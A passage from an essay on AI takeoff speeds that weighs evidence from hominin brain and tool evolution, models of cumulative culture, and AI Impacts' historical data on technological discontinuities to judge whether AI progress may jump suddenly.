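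But size alone can't explain ability. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies in which some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. That gap is wider than the one between the average person and a gorilla, though counting errors may account for some of it. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall hominin that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a braincase of about 430 millilitres. It still made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

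### Steady growth or a few bursts

Brain volume grew from 450 to 1,350 millilitres in three million years, which averaged less than a hundredth of a millilitre per generation if a generation lasted 25 years. Palaeontologists disagree about whether the growth was steady or came in bursts with long pauses between them.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, assembled 285 measurements of hominin braincases. Many fossils have uncertain dates, body weights or species labels, so the team ran its analysis 1,000 times with different plausible values. Within each species, brains grew relative to bodies over time. This growth was faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. The appearance of new species did not in itself predict larger brains. An earlier analysis by Andrew Du and colleagues, described in Lab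 Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*, used 94 skulls from 13 species and also found gradual growth. Most of it occurred within species, but the appearance of larger-brained species and the extinction of smaller-brained ones also contributed.

The 2023 review, by contrast, finds long periods within the overall trend when brains hardly grew, both in single regions and across the Old World. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*, a wide-ranging paper from 2026, describes two bursts of growth in relative brain size, with very little in between. The first came a little over two million years ago with *Homo habilis*, and the second about 300,000 years ago with *Homo sapiens*.

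Gaps in the record can produce apparent bursts, just as a missing model size can make a graph of test scores look steep. Relative brain size also rises when bodies shrink, and the 2026 paper attributes much of the most recent increase to smaller bodies. Püschel and colleagues have the stronger case, since they allowed for both body weight and uncertain dates. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* independently supports their finding that growth sped up. It compared several statistical models of relative brain size in hominins, and its scores imply that accelerating growth had about 18 times as much support as steady growth.

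### Toddlers, apes and stone tools

Skulls show brain size but not ability, so one way to compare abilities is to give living apes and people the same tests. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each completed 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, comparing quantities or reaching something with a stick. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing gesture or copying a solution the experimenter had demonstrated.

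On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both answered about 68% of trials correctly, and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. Chimpanzees did better than the children at adding quantities and using the stick, while the children were better at using a noise or a change of shape to find a reward. A child's brain at that age is already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, so a larger brain had not improved every ability.

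The results measure only part of the difference between the species. The children had been talking for only about a year, and human adults would do far better on harder physical problems. The apes also had to interpret the gestures of an experimenter from another species. The social scores of 74% for children and 35% for apes don't mean that children have twice the social ability, because guessing alone would score 33% or 50% on some tasks. The experiment does establish that the gap opens early and is larger for some abilities than for others. Herrmann and colleagues think that early social skills let children learn what their group already knows, and that most adult abilities follow from this.

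Stone tools give a longer record. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps in 62 stone toolmaking methods from 57 sites. They wanted to know when cumulative culture began, in which people build on inherited techniques that no individual could have invented alone. For comparison, they counted the steps in tools made by other primates, by inexperienced people and by striking stones at random.

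| Period | Steps in making a tool |
|---|---|
| Comparison without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

According to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), consistent evidence of controlled fire, hearths, and stone blades fixed to handles dates from the same later period. Hominin brains also began to overlap in size with modern ones then.

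The longest sequence grew by three steps from the first period to the second, and by eleven from the second to the third. The larger increase may not have been a jump, because the third period covers 600,000 years and its range doesn't show when the 18-step tools appeared. If a later period has more sites, it is also more likely to include an extreme case. The shortest sequences hardly changed, so people kept making simple tools alongside the complex ones.

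A small improvement in reliability could also have had a large effect on the longest sequences, as with the AI models on long tasks. Suppose a learner copies each step in making a tool correctly 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the tool. The learner then has a 48% chance of completing seven steps and a 15% chance of completing 18. Raising accuracy to 96% per step raises the chance of completing 18 steps to 48%, the same as for seven steps before.

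The main change came much earlier by another measure, how deeply toolmakers nest one group of actions inside another. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026) found that the difference between chimpanzees and the makers of Oldowan tools, the oldest common type, was about a third as large as the difference between the Oldowan and the later Acheulean, which includes the first handaxes. The Acheulean began about 1.8 million years ago, more than a million years before the count of steps rose sharply.

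### A late revolution or a long accumulation

Some archaeologists place the decisive change later still. Richard Klein argued that people began to behave in a fully modern way only about 50,000 years ago. From around that time, sites in Europe and elsewhere contain cave paintings, carved figures, ornaments and many specialised tools of bone and stone, and people soon reached places such as Australia. Skeletons had looked modern for well over 100,000 years by then, so Klein proposed that a genetic change had reorganised the brain, perhaps for language, without altering the skull. If he is right, the step from apes to humans included a very large gain in ability with no increase in brain size.

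Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000) that this impression came from comparing Europe before and after modern people arrived there. In Africa, they found that supposedly modern behaviours, such as making blades, using pigments, exchanging goods over long distances and fishing, appeared one at a time over more than 200,000 years. Archaeologists have since dated engraved ochre and shell beads from southern Africa to more than 70,000 years ago. Genetic studies have found that the ancestors of some southern African peoples separated from other populations well over 100,000 years ago. All living peoples have the same capacity for language and invention, so that capacity is probably older than the separation, unless later mixing spread it.

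The gradual case is better supported, but the record is uneven. Several of the early African practices appear, vanish and return thousands of years later. Researchers also disagree about how early cumulative culture began. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the first evidence between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began making tools that are very hard to learn to make by observation alone. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (2025) argues that individuals could in principle have worked out the earlier techniques alone. Wooden tools and spoken instructions would have left little trace, so stone tools can only give a latest possible date for the start of cumulative culture.

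### What follows if brains did not need to grow a hundredfold

Yudkowsky first draws a modest conclusion from this history. Going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size, even to accommodate five million years of better neural algorithms. He thinks this counts against any model in which linear gains in cognition always require exponentially more hardware.

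Humans have about three times as many neurons as great apes. That rules out models in which each step in ability takes a much larger factor, but not models in which each doubling of neurons brings the same gain. Under those models, the step from ape to human is worth 1.6 doublings. A small worm has about 300 neurons and a great ape about 29 billion, a difference of about 26 doublings, so the distance from ape to human should be about 6% of the distance from worm to ape. Even 6% might be too much for the physical tasks that Herrmann and colleagues gave to toddlers, but it seems far too little for the ability to build on earlier inventions. There is no agreed scale of ability that runs from worms to people, so the evidence for a jump is strong only for someone who already thinks the right measure is closer to technology than to finding hidden food.

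Yudkowsky also believes that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is algorithmic. This makes the difference weaker evidence against a rule that relates capability to effective compute, meaning hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If brains tripled in size and their algorithms became thirty times as efficient, effective compute rose ninetyfold, or by about six and a half doublings, and the gain in capability might fit the rule. But defending the rule this way makes it no longer reassuring about sudden jumps, because the gain came with very little extra hardware.

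### Why a costly brain grew anyway

Yudkowsky's next argument concerns the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. In a species near equilibrium, natural selection should divide energy among the organs so that a little more would bring about the same benefit in any of them. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, the brain should shrink and the spare energy should go to other organs. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms increased the benefit of each added piece of brain, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

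In a simple model, whether better algorithms lead to larger brains depends on how the benefit of a brain grows with its size and efficiency. Let B be the size of the brain, A the efficiency of its algorithms and c the reproductive success lost per unit of size. If the benefit, also measured in reproductive success, is logarithmic, selection favours the B that maximises ln(A·B) − c·B, which is B = 1/c. This doesn't depend on A, so better algorithms don't change the brain's size. If the benefit is instead the square root of A·B, the best size is B = A/(4c²), so algorithms four times as efficient produce a brain four times as large.

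Yudkowsky's inference therefore counts against logarithmic returns if the burden of each unit of brain, c, stayed the same, but it is compatible with diminishing returns, since an exponent of one half is below 1. And c may have fallen. In the logarithmic case, cutting c to a quarter also makes the brain four times as large, with no improvement in algorithms. Herculano-Houzel and a colleague have proposed a change of this sort. They calculated that a large ape on raw food cannot eat for enough hours a day to support many more neurons, and suggested that *Homo erectus* escaped this limit by cooking. Fiercer competition within groups would have had a similar effect by raising the rewards of intelligence.

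Yudkowsky credits algorithms because, he argues, evolution would have produced humans sooner if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, since organs can change size quickly under strong selection. But a limit on food would explain the delay equally well. He acknowledges that we can learn almost nothing from fossils about how much a larger brain gains when its algorithms stay the same. Difficult births may also have limited head size, but Neanderthals' brains may have been larger than ours, which suggests that this limit was not strict.

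### Whether each step took longer than the last

Finally, Yudkowsky infers from the timing that each improvement in cognition was not much harder to evolve than the one before. If it had been, the later stages should have taken far longer. But *Homo erectus* appeared about 3.2 million years after Yudkowsky's starting point in *Australopithecus*, and modern humans followed about 1.8 million years after that.

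Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that these are just three named fossils, and that nobody has shown that the two intervals contain equal amounts of progress. Even brain volume doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on how growth is measured. Suppose a lineage's brain volume grows from 450 to 900 millilitres in 1.5 million years and from 900 to 1,350 in the next 1.5 million. Growth is steady in millilitres but slows when measured in doublings, since the first interval contains a full doubling and the second only 0.58 of one. Yudkowsky replies that tools, campfires and throat anatomy all seem to show steady or accelerating change. The acceleration that Püschel, Paige and their colleagues found supports him, at least for brains and tools.

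Time is a poor measure of evolutionary effort, however, because selection for intelligence probably intensified as hominins came to depend on it. Yudkowsky accepts this but answers with a formula from population genetics. A new mutation that raises reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of size N, and takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations to spread. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes about 8,750. If later improvements had brought much smaller advantages, evolution would have nearly stopped.

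The formula sets a minimum for each mutation's reproductive benefit, not its cognitive benefit. Where rivals compete over who is cleverest, a tiny improvement in thinking can bring many more children. Yudkowsky concedes this for sexual selection and says estimates for AI should allow for it.

He also argues that if returns diminished strongly, other species should have nearly caught up, whereas a single species dominates. Chimpanzees fit this argument, but extinct hominins fit it less well. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and lived until about 40,000 years ago, and cumulative culture may have begun before their ancestors and ours separated. *Homo sapiens* had close competitors for most of its existence, so its sole dominance is recent. Those competitors had inherited much of the same advance, however, so their presence doesn't show that an ape could have caught up.

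The step could also look easier than it was, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study the question. Yudkowsky compares this to a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five very hard locks. The few who succeed will tend to have spent similar times on each lock, even if some locks were much harder than others. By this reasoning, very improbable steps in evolution should be far apart in Earth's history, so one is unlikely to have occurred in the few million years since *Australopithecus*. The argument depends on contested rules for reasoning about observers, but it gives some support to his view that the step from apes to humans did not require extraordinary luck.

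### A jump by which clock

Whether all this was a jump depends first on which ability we consider. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by a group that studies AI forecasting, points out that natural selection rewarded surviving and prospering in the short term. It is unclear whether humans were disproportionately better at that than earlier hominins, so there may have been no jump in that ability. The case for a jump in cumulative culture is much stronger.

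Cumulative culture looks like a jump relative to the resources added. Humans, with 16 billion cortical neurons, depend on it, while primates with 6 to 9 billion have never developed anything close to it. Nothing in the trend across other animals suggested that one more doubling would matter so much. How relevant this is to AI depends partly on whether the ape brain was a special case, as rwallace maintains.

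The step was also fast in evolutionary time. Animals have had nervous systems for more than 500 million years, and hominins have existed for little more than the last 1% of that. Their brain growth even sped up, which Püschel and colleagues think is consistent with feedback between brain size and culture, technology or language. That resembles the early part of a runaway process, but brains later stopped growing and then shrank.

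Measured in years, the biological change from apes to humans was gradual. No generation would have noticed that its children had larger brains, and tools stayed much the same for thousands of years at a time. The great increase in human power came later, with farming and then industry, although brains had stopped growing. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and began to farm about 12,000 years ago, so people with brains of roughly modern size lived as hunter-gatherers for about 96% of the species' history.

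## Can the human step be set aside as a special case?

Of everything in the human record, cumulative culture looks most like a jump, because it appeared with fewer than two extra doublings of neurons. Sceptics can accept this and still hold that diminishing returns generally rule out sudden jumps, if the human step had a special cause that does not apply to AI.

Scientists often set an exception aside for this kind of reason. Galileo's rule that heavy and light bodies fall equally fast fails for feathers, and physicists attribute this to air resistance. They can measure air resistance in other ways, and they know that the Moon has no air, so they could predict that the rule would hold for feathers there. In 1971 the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon, and the two landed together.

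The feather example suggests a fair test for excluding the human step. People should be able to identify the special feature without knowing the outcome, AI development should lack that feature, and the explanation should make a testable prediction.

### The ability that apes lacked

The 2010 essay is subtitled *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, and rwallace's case for "only" depends on how uneven chimpanzees' abilities are. The essay credits a chimpanzee with more raw computing power than the largest supercomputers of the time, and with perception, movement and social reasoning far beyond anything engineers could build. Yet chimpanzees trained in sign language could not parse a sentence as well as the text adventure games on a Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s. The essay argues that symbolic intelligence made such a difference because nearly everything else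 was already in place.

rwallace thinks computers cannot repeat this, because their symbol processing never lagged and researchers had also worked hard on vision and pattern matching. Another such leap would require researchers to shun some key area completely for a long time, and then add it to a system that was highly developed in every other way. The essay therefore recommends steady progress on all fronts as the one reliable safeguard.

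In the comments under *The Curve of Capability*, Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees were not lopsided but "complete packages designed for an environment", and that a modest change to them had enormous effects. He said that rwallace had merely asserted that no other such jump exists, and he suggested that the ability to modify one's own code might bring one. He also thought it was a mistake to describe what humans gained as symbolic processing.

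A zoologist studying apes five million years ago could have listed many things they couldn't do, such as digest grass, find their way by echoes or do long division. Nothing about the apes would have shown which missing ability would make all their others far more useful. We can identify it only because we know what happened next, so lopsidedness fails the first part of the test. Another commenter inferred that if apes had a huge gap in their abilities that nobody could have seen, humans may have one too.

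Other commenters suggested where it might be. Human brains have unreliable memories and no backups, and neither people nor AI programs could effectively redesign themselves. Brains are also slow at anything that must happen in sequence. Yudkowsky notes that neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so a person's thinking can go through at most about a hundred consecutive steps in that time. An ordinary processor of 2013 could carry out about a billion steps a second.

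rwallace agreed that people alone have gaps, but answered that people with computers do not. Nobody can prove that no gap remains, rwallace added, but the longer people look without finding one, the less likely it is. That is reasonable evidence about gaps that people know how to look for. It wouldn't have helped the apes.

By rwallace's description, the Commodore 64 was as lopsided as the chimpanzee, but in the opposite direction. It could parse sentences and do arithmetic, but it couldn't recognise a face or cross a room. One commenter asked whether computers weren't still like this, in which case the first to acquire general intelligence would have a huge advantage even before it modified itself.

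A defender of the essay pointed out that Yudkowsky hadn't shown that another jump exists, either. That is true, and it leaves the question open, but the sceptics' argument works only if there isn't another jump.

### What natural selection was rewarding

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offers a more promising explanation in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expects AI to transform the world through a rapid but continuous acceleration, because it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse AI first, and it will already have large effects. Apes and humans seem to be a counterexample, since no slightly worse civilisation of near-humans came before ours.

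Christiano argues that, for most of the history of the ancestors of chimpanzees and humans, evolution did not select for being better at science, technology or passing on culture. Those abilities could remain poor even if a few simple changes would have improved them greatly. Once they began to affect survival, selection produced those changes quickly. AI developers, by contrast, want useful machines from the start. The wiki page *Changing selection pressures argument* says that developers will always be trying to make AI systems better at science, so no similar change of target should occur.

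An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce an apparent jump. Suppose selection can improve a rewarded ability by one point every thousand generations, while an unrewarded ability improves by only 0.05 points as a side effect of other changes. After 100,000 generations, the unrewarded ability has gained five points. If the environment then starts to reward it, it gains a hundred points over the next 100,000 generations. Progress becomes twenty times as fast, although each improvement is no easier to find than before. If a breeder had rewarded the ability throughout, it would have gained a hundred points in each period.

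Many animals may gain little from being clever. In a published discussion with Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman cited claims that the correlation between IQ and job performance is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, about 0.4 for simpler jobs and about 0.2 for repetitive manual work. He guessed that it might be 0.1 or 0.05 for an animal that has no hands, such as an elephant or an orca, or for one that spends its life grazing. Intelligence would then bring such animals four to ten times less reproductive benefit. Biologists could in principle replace these guesses by measuring how much cleverness helps an animal to breed, so identifying the special feature doesn't depend on knowing that humans later built cities.

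AI Impacts infers from this explanation that selection for human-like success all along could have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. The small-brained toolmakers of Flores fit this prediction fairly well, although they may have inherited their skills from ancestors with larger brains.

Richard Ngo, who named the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), thought it had received surprisingly little scrutiny given its influence. One puzzle is why apes would not have evolved such easy improvements, since even a little culture seems useful to them. He explored this in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*. He counted a change as simple if about 100,000 years of moderate selection for early forms of culture could produce it, which is far less time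 than separates humans from chimpanzees.

Ngo then imagined somebody breeding monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect much smoother progress than in the human case. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting progress to be about as uneven as it was for humans, because the difficulty might lie in the abilities themselves rather than in what evolution happened to reward. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can run the experiment.

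Another objection is that humans were never selected for algebra or spaceflight either. People can do both because of abilities that evolved for other purposes. If selecting for one thing can produce a large gain in another, AI developers may get sudden gains they weren't aiming for. Much of AI training does not target usefulness directly, since a language model first learns to predict text.

A similar dispute concerns differences among people. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* starts from Albert Einstein's work in 1905, when he was employed full-time at the Swiss patent office. That year he proposed that light comes in particles, explained the random motion of specks in a liquid and introduced special relativity. His brain had not needed three times as much training as other physicists' brains. The essay concludes that near this level of ability, small changes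 to a mind can greatly increase what it accomplishes, even without self-improvement.

One commenter argued, much as Christiano did, that humans evolved under little selection for skill at abstract physics, so a brain that happened to be well suited to it could be far ahead of the rest. Developers already train AI systems on many kinds of abstract problems, which should leave less to gain from a lucky adjustment. Another commenter added that John von Neumann is said to have envied Einstein's physical intuition, while Einstein lacked von Neumann's mathematical skill, as one would expect if their brains suited different tasks. Others pointed out that the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, so Einstein may have needed only a small lead.

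But the commenter who compared Einstein with von Neumann still saw a risk that someone could achieve a large jump by training a fairly ordinary AI for a task nobody had thought of training it for, or by inventing a better method of training. Something like this happened in 2024, when OpenAI began to use reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length. The company reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems and that the new one, o1, solved 74%. The gain took extra computation, both for the new training and for the longer answers.

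Christiano's explanation does better on the test than lopsidedness, but it rules out less than sceptics might want. It gives a reason to expect smooth progress in abilities that developers have long measured and pursued, but not in abilities they have ignored or in the period just after they change what they reward.

### Knowledge that builds up

In a comment on the 2010 essay, Perplexed objected that symbolic thought mattered mainly because it made culture possible, and that humans stand out for how much cleverer they became collectively. rwallace replied that this was why adding language to a chimpanzee had made such a dramatic difference. If most of the gain came from a one-time change in how knowledge accumulates, larger brains or better algorithms might never bring a comparable gain.

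A simple model shows how a small improvement in learning could have such large effects. Suppose each generation passes on a fixed share f of what it knows. It also builds on the knowledge it received, which adds 5% to the total, and makes one further discovery from scratch. If f is below 95%, knowledge levels off at 1/(0.95 − f) discoveries, because losses eventually match gains. If f is higher, knowledge keeps growing.

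| Share passed on | What happens to knowledge |
|---|---|
| 50% | Levels off at about 2 discoveries |
| 90% | Levels off at 20 |
| 94% | Levels off at 100 |
| 95% | Grows by one discovery per generation |
| 96% | Grows by about 1% per generation |
| 100% | Grows by about 5% per generation |

Going from 50% to 90% makes learning far more reliable but still limits the species to 20 discoveries, whereas going from 94% to 96% removes the limit. The neutrons in Fermi's pile behaved the same way.

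In a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, the threshold also depends on the number of people. Learners try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. Average skill changes each generation by −α + β(ln N + 0.577), where α is the typical loss in copying, β measures how widely learners' results vary, and N is the number of learners. If α is seven times β, skills improve only with more than about 600 learners. If α is eight times β, the minimum is about 1,700. Large populations can therefore maintain skills that small ones lose, but each equal increase in difficulty multiplies the population required.

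Yudkowsky takes this kind of explanation seriously. No single human brain invented nuclear weapons, and the more of the human achievement we credit to numbers and communication, the less we should credit to larger brains and better algorithms. He compares this to working out which investments earned last year's return. If the whole portfolio gained 20%, then the more of that gain came from shares, the less can have come from bonds.

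One reply is that these causes depend on one another. Yudkowsky thinks that if chimpanzees had devices that transferred skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Communication is worth much more to minds that have something complicated to communicate, so we can't simply attribute a separate share of the result to each cause.

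He also questions whether humans have already gained most of the benefits of communication. People pass on skills slowly and with many errors. AIs could copy a complete skill exactly, or run thousands of copies of the best mind available, all sharing their thoughts. Compared with that, humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold.

Yudkowsky then gives the sceptics' answer that the first 1% could still be worth more than the other 99%. Suppose a civilisation's achievements depend on how much work its best-informed member can draw on, meaning their own work plus a share of everyone else's.

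| Population | Share of others' work each can use | Work the best-informed member can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | about 1 million |
| 100 million | 100% | 100 million |

In a population of a hundred million, sharing the first 1% of everyone's work multiplies the work each person can draw on by a million, and sharing the other 99% multiplies it by only another hundred. A thousand people who share 1% have more to draw on than a hundred million who share nothing, but even if the thousand share everything, they have far less than a hundred million who share 1%.

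Even so, a hundredfold gain would be a very large jump. This calculation also adds up work without letting one discovery speed up the next, whereas knowledge compounds in the earlier model. If we ignore discoveries made from scratch, a population that passes on 96% of its knowledge multiplies its total by about 54 over 400 generations, while one that passes on everything multiplies it by about 300 million. Whether humans have used up most of the benefit of sharing therefore depends on how strongly knowledge builds on itself. Yudkowsky offers the printing press as evidence that they haven't, because its returns seem to have been greater than those from speech or writing.

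He finds less merit in the related idea that humans crossed a threshold beyond which a mind can understand anything. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a "General Intelligence Theorem" guarantees this, and the characters have never met a superintelligence. The idea resembles the result in computation theory that a simple machine with unlimited time and memory can imitate any other computer. But an immortal person could follow the rules for simulating John von Neumann on an endless paper tape without understanding any of von Neumann's mathematics. An immortal mouse would pass the same threshold. Some people try to learn linear algebra and fail, so minds evidently still have room to improve.

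Yudkowsky's general reply is that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains have kept coming. He accepts that human ancestors crossed important thresholds but doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed all of them, especially since people cannot run on extra hardware or rewrite their own code. He concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim that some gain was the last of its kind.

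Culture does well on the first part of the test, because researchers can measure how faithfully living apes and children learn from others. It is harder to say whether AI lacks it. In a late 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that a sharp cultural shift caused part of the human jump and that AI training would include nothing similar. He is right in one sense, because language models learn from an enormous store of human knowledge from the beginning. But they have never had a culture of their own, in which each system adds to what others have learned, and acquiring one could be a comparable change.

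### Copying between developers

rwallace's point about copying passes the test more easily than the other explanations. Biologists knew long before this debate that genes rarely cross between animal species, and companies plainly do borrow one another's ideas. The explanation predicts that rivals will soon match a large advance, and they often do. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

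Copying limits a leader less when the leader improves faster. If a leader's capability doubles every D months and its rivals are L months behind, its lead is a factor of 2^(L/D). With a delay of four months, a leader whose capability doubles every year is 26% ahead, while one whose capability doubles every month is ahead by a factor of sixteen. Secrecy or a shortage of hardware would lengthen the delay.

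Copying can also increase the total gain. Humans became powerful largely because they copied one another, so ease of copying makes AI development more like human culture. If every laboratory soon adopted a new ability, the world would have many more highly capable machines than if one company kept it to itself.

### Why observers find themselves after the step

rwallace briefly suggests a quite different explanation, that most conscious observers should expect to find themselves in a universe where the leap to intelligence happens exactly once. The essay leaves the reasoning for another occasion, but it presumably relies on observer selection, the effect that Yudkowsky illustrated with his lockpickers.

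Suppose ten million planets have ape-like animals. If the human step is easy and happens on half of these planets, five million will have someone who can ask how hard it was. If it is so hard that it happens on one in a million, ten will. In both cases, everyone who asks lives on a planet where the step happened, so the fact that it happened on Earth seems to give no evidence about whether it was easy.

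Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Under one rule, the self-indication assumption, we should favour theories on which more observers like us exist. If all these planets have equally large populations, we should then favour the easy step by 500,000 to 1. So the explanation depends on an unresolved question about probability, although many people find the more cautious conclusion natural.

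Even the cautious conclusion is only about how often the step happens. Observer selection doesn't reduce the size of the gain it brought. A lottery winner can infer that the prize exists, though not that winning is common. Similarly, the human case shows that fewer than two doublings of neurons, together with whatever else changed, can be enough for a very large gain.

The human step also doesn't show that such a jump can happen only once. Anyone living after the first jump and before a second would see only one in the past, whether or not another was about to happen. And even if the step was hard for evolution, it needn't be as hard for engineers, who can search for such a step deliberately and study working human brains.

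### How uneven AI systems are

Some AI systems of 2025 were nearly lopsided in rwallace's sense. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten areas of human cognitive ability, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

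A language model normally stops learning when its training ends. It can use what is in the current conversation, and developers can let it save notes or search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such methods as workarounds for the model's inability to keep learning.

This effect showed up in practice in 2025, when Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. An employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discounts. Within days it was offering them again, whereas a human shopkeeper would probably have remembered the lesson.

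Models also have little control over what they study. A commenter on *evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asks readers to imagine spending a week trying to think of a good new AI experiment while reading only text that someone else picks at random, at exactly one second per word. A person in that position couldn't skip what they already knew or stop to think about what puzzled them. Language models do much of their learning in a similar way. Another commenter doubted that learners gain much from choosing their own lessons unless data are scarce.

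AI Impacts considers the argument that a machine must reach some minimum in every relevant ability before it can replace a person, by which time it will be far better than people at some of them. For example, a self-driving car that was safe in all conditions might be much better than any human driver at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could suddenly improve when such cars became common. AI Impacts replies that similar jumps should then occur whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large discontinuities are rare. A new machine can also start by working alongside people who make up for its weaknesses, which makes those weaknesses matter less.

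Human help makes the early gains more gradual, but it can leave a large gain until the end. If a job requires 100 hours of human work and an AI can do 90 of those hours a hundred times faster, the AI finishes its part in less than an hour and people need ten hours for the rest. If the AI then learns to do the rest just as quickly, the total falls from about eleven hours to one.

In 2010, rwallace wrote that people were working on every path that looked even slightly promising. This was true of memory, at least. Researchers have known since 1989 that neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn new things, and have been trying to prevent it ever since. But a gap can persist even when people are working on it, because the problem is hard. Programmers worked on Go for decades before they found a method that could make good use of faster hardware.

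rwallace also wrote that computer vision was not clearly worse than one would expect from the effort and computing power available. Two years later, a neural network called AlexNet entered a leading image-recognition contest in which a program could make five guesses about each picture. It missed the right answer for about 15% of the pictures, while the next best entry missed it for 26%. A small group of researchers had kept working on such networks while most of the field preferred other methods. Nobody had shunned the approach completely, as rwallace thought a leap would require, but it still had a large gain left to give.

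The memory gap differs from the apes' gap because people have identified it in advance. Developers can measure it and work on it, so by Christiano's argument improvement should be fairly steady. The models of culture allow for a sharper change. A million copies of an AI accumulate a million days of experience every day, or about 2,700 years' worth, and much of what one copy learns never reaches the others. Many copies would learn the same things, so sharing their experience would be worth much less than 2,700 years of distinct experience. But in the simple model of culture, an increase of two percentage points in the share of knowledge passed on was enough to replace a fixed ceiling with continuing growth.

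## How often have technologies, economies and AI systems left a steady trend?

The history of technology offers many more cases than the single step from apes to humans. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts gathered records of technological performance, such as the heights of buildings and the speed of messages, and looked for points where progress suddenly left its earlier trend.

### Years of progress at once

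AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate. Five of those years have already passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher also judged that the earlier trend had been clear enough to make the new point a real surprise.

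The study covered 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, 15 had one of more than a century, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. The earliest was the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, from about 2650 BC, and the latest was a superconductor discovered in 1987. The others included the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the atomic bomb.

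Twelve of the 38 trends jumped, nearly a third, but ordinary technologies probably jump less often. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly by offering a reward, and searched the internet for pictures of abrupt graphs. They therefore treat the proportion as a loose upper limit. Someone else later counted jumps among 50 technologies from a general Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps, and found 12 big discontinuities. Perhaps four of these, or 8% of the technologies, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, though the count relied heavily on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles.

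Turning such proportions into a yearly chance is harder still. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of each trend and made up 1.4% of new data points. For a field that produces ten notable systems a year, the rate per year implies a 0.1% chance of a jump each year, while the share of data points implies about 13%. These estimates differ so much because some of the records span thousands of years with very few entries.

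Jumps were far more common in single features of a product than in broader measures. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. One reason may be that a designer can greatly improve one feature by neglecting the rest. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a short message, that was a jump equal to about 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

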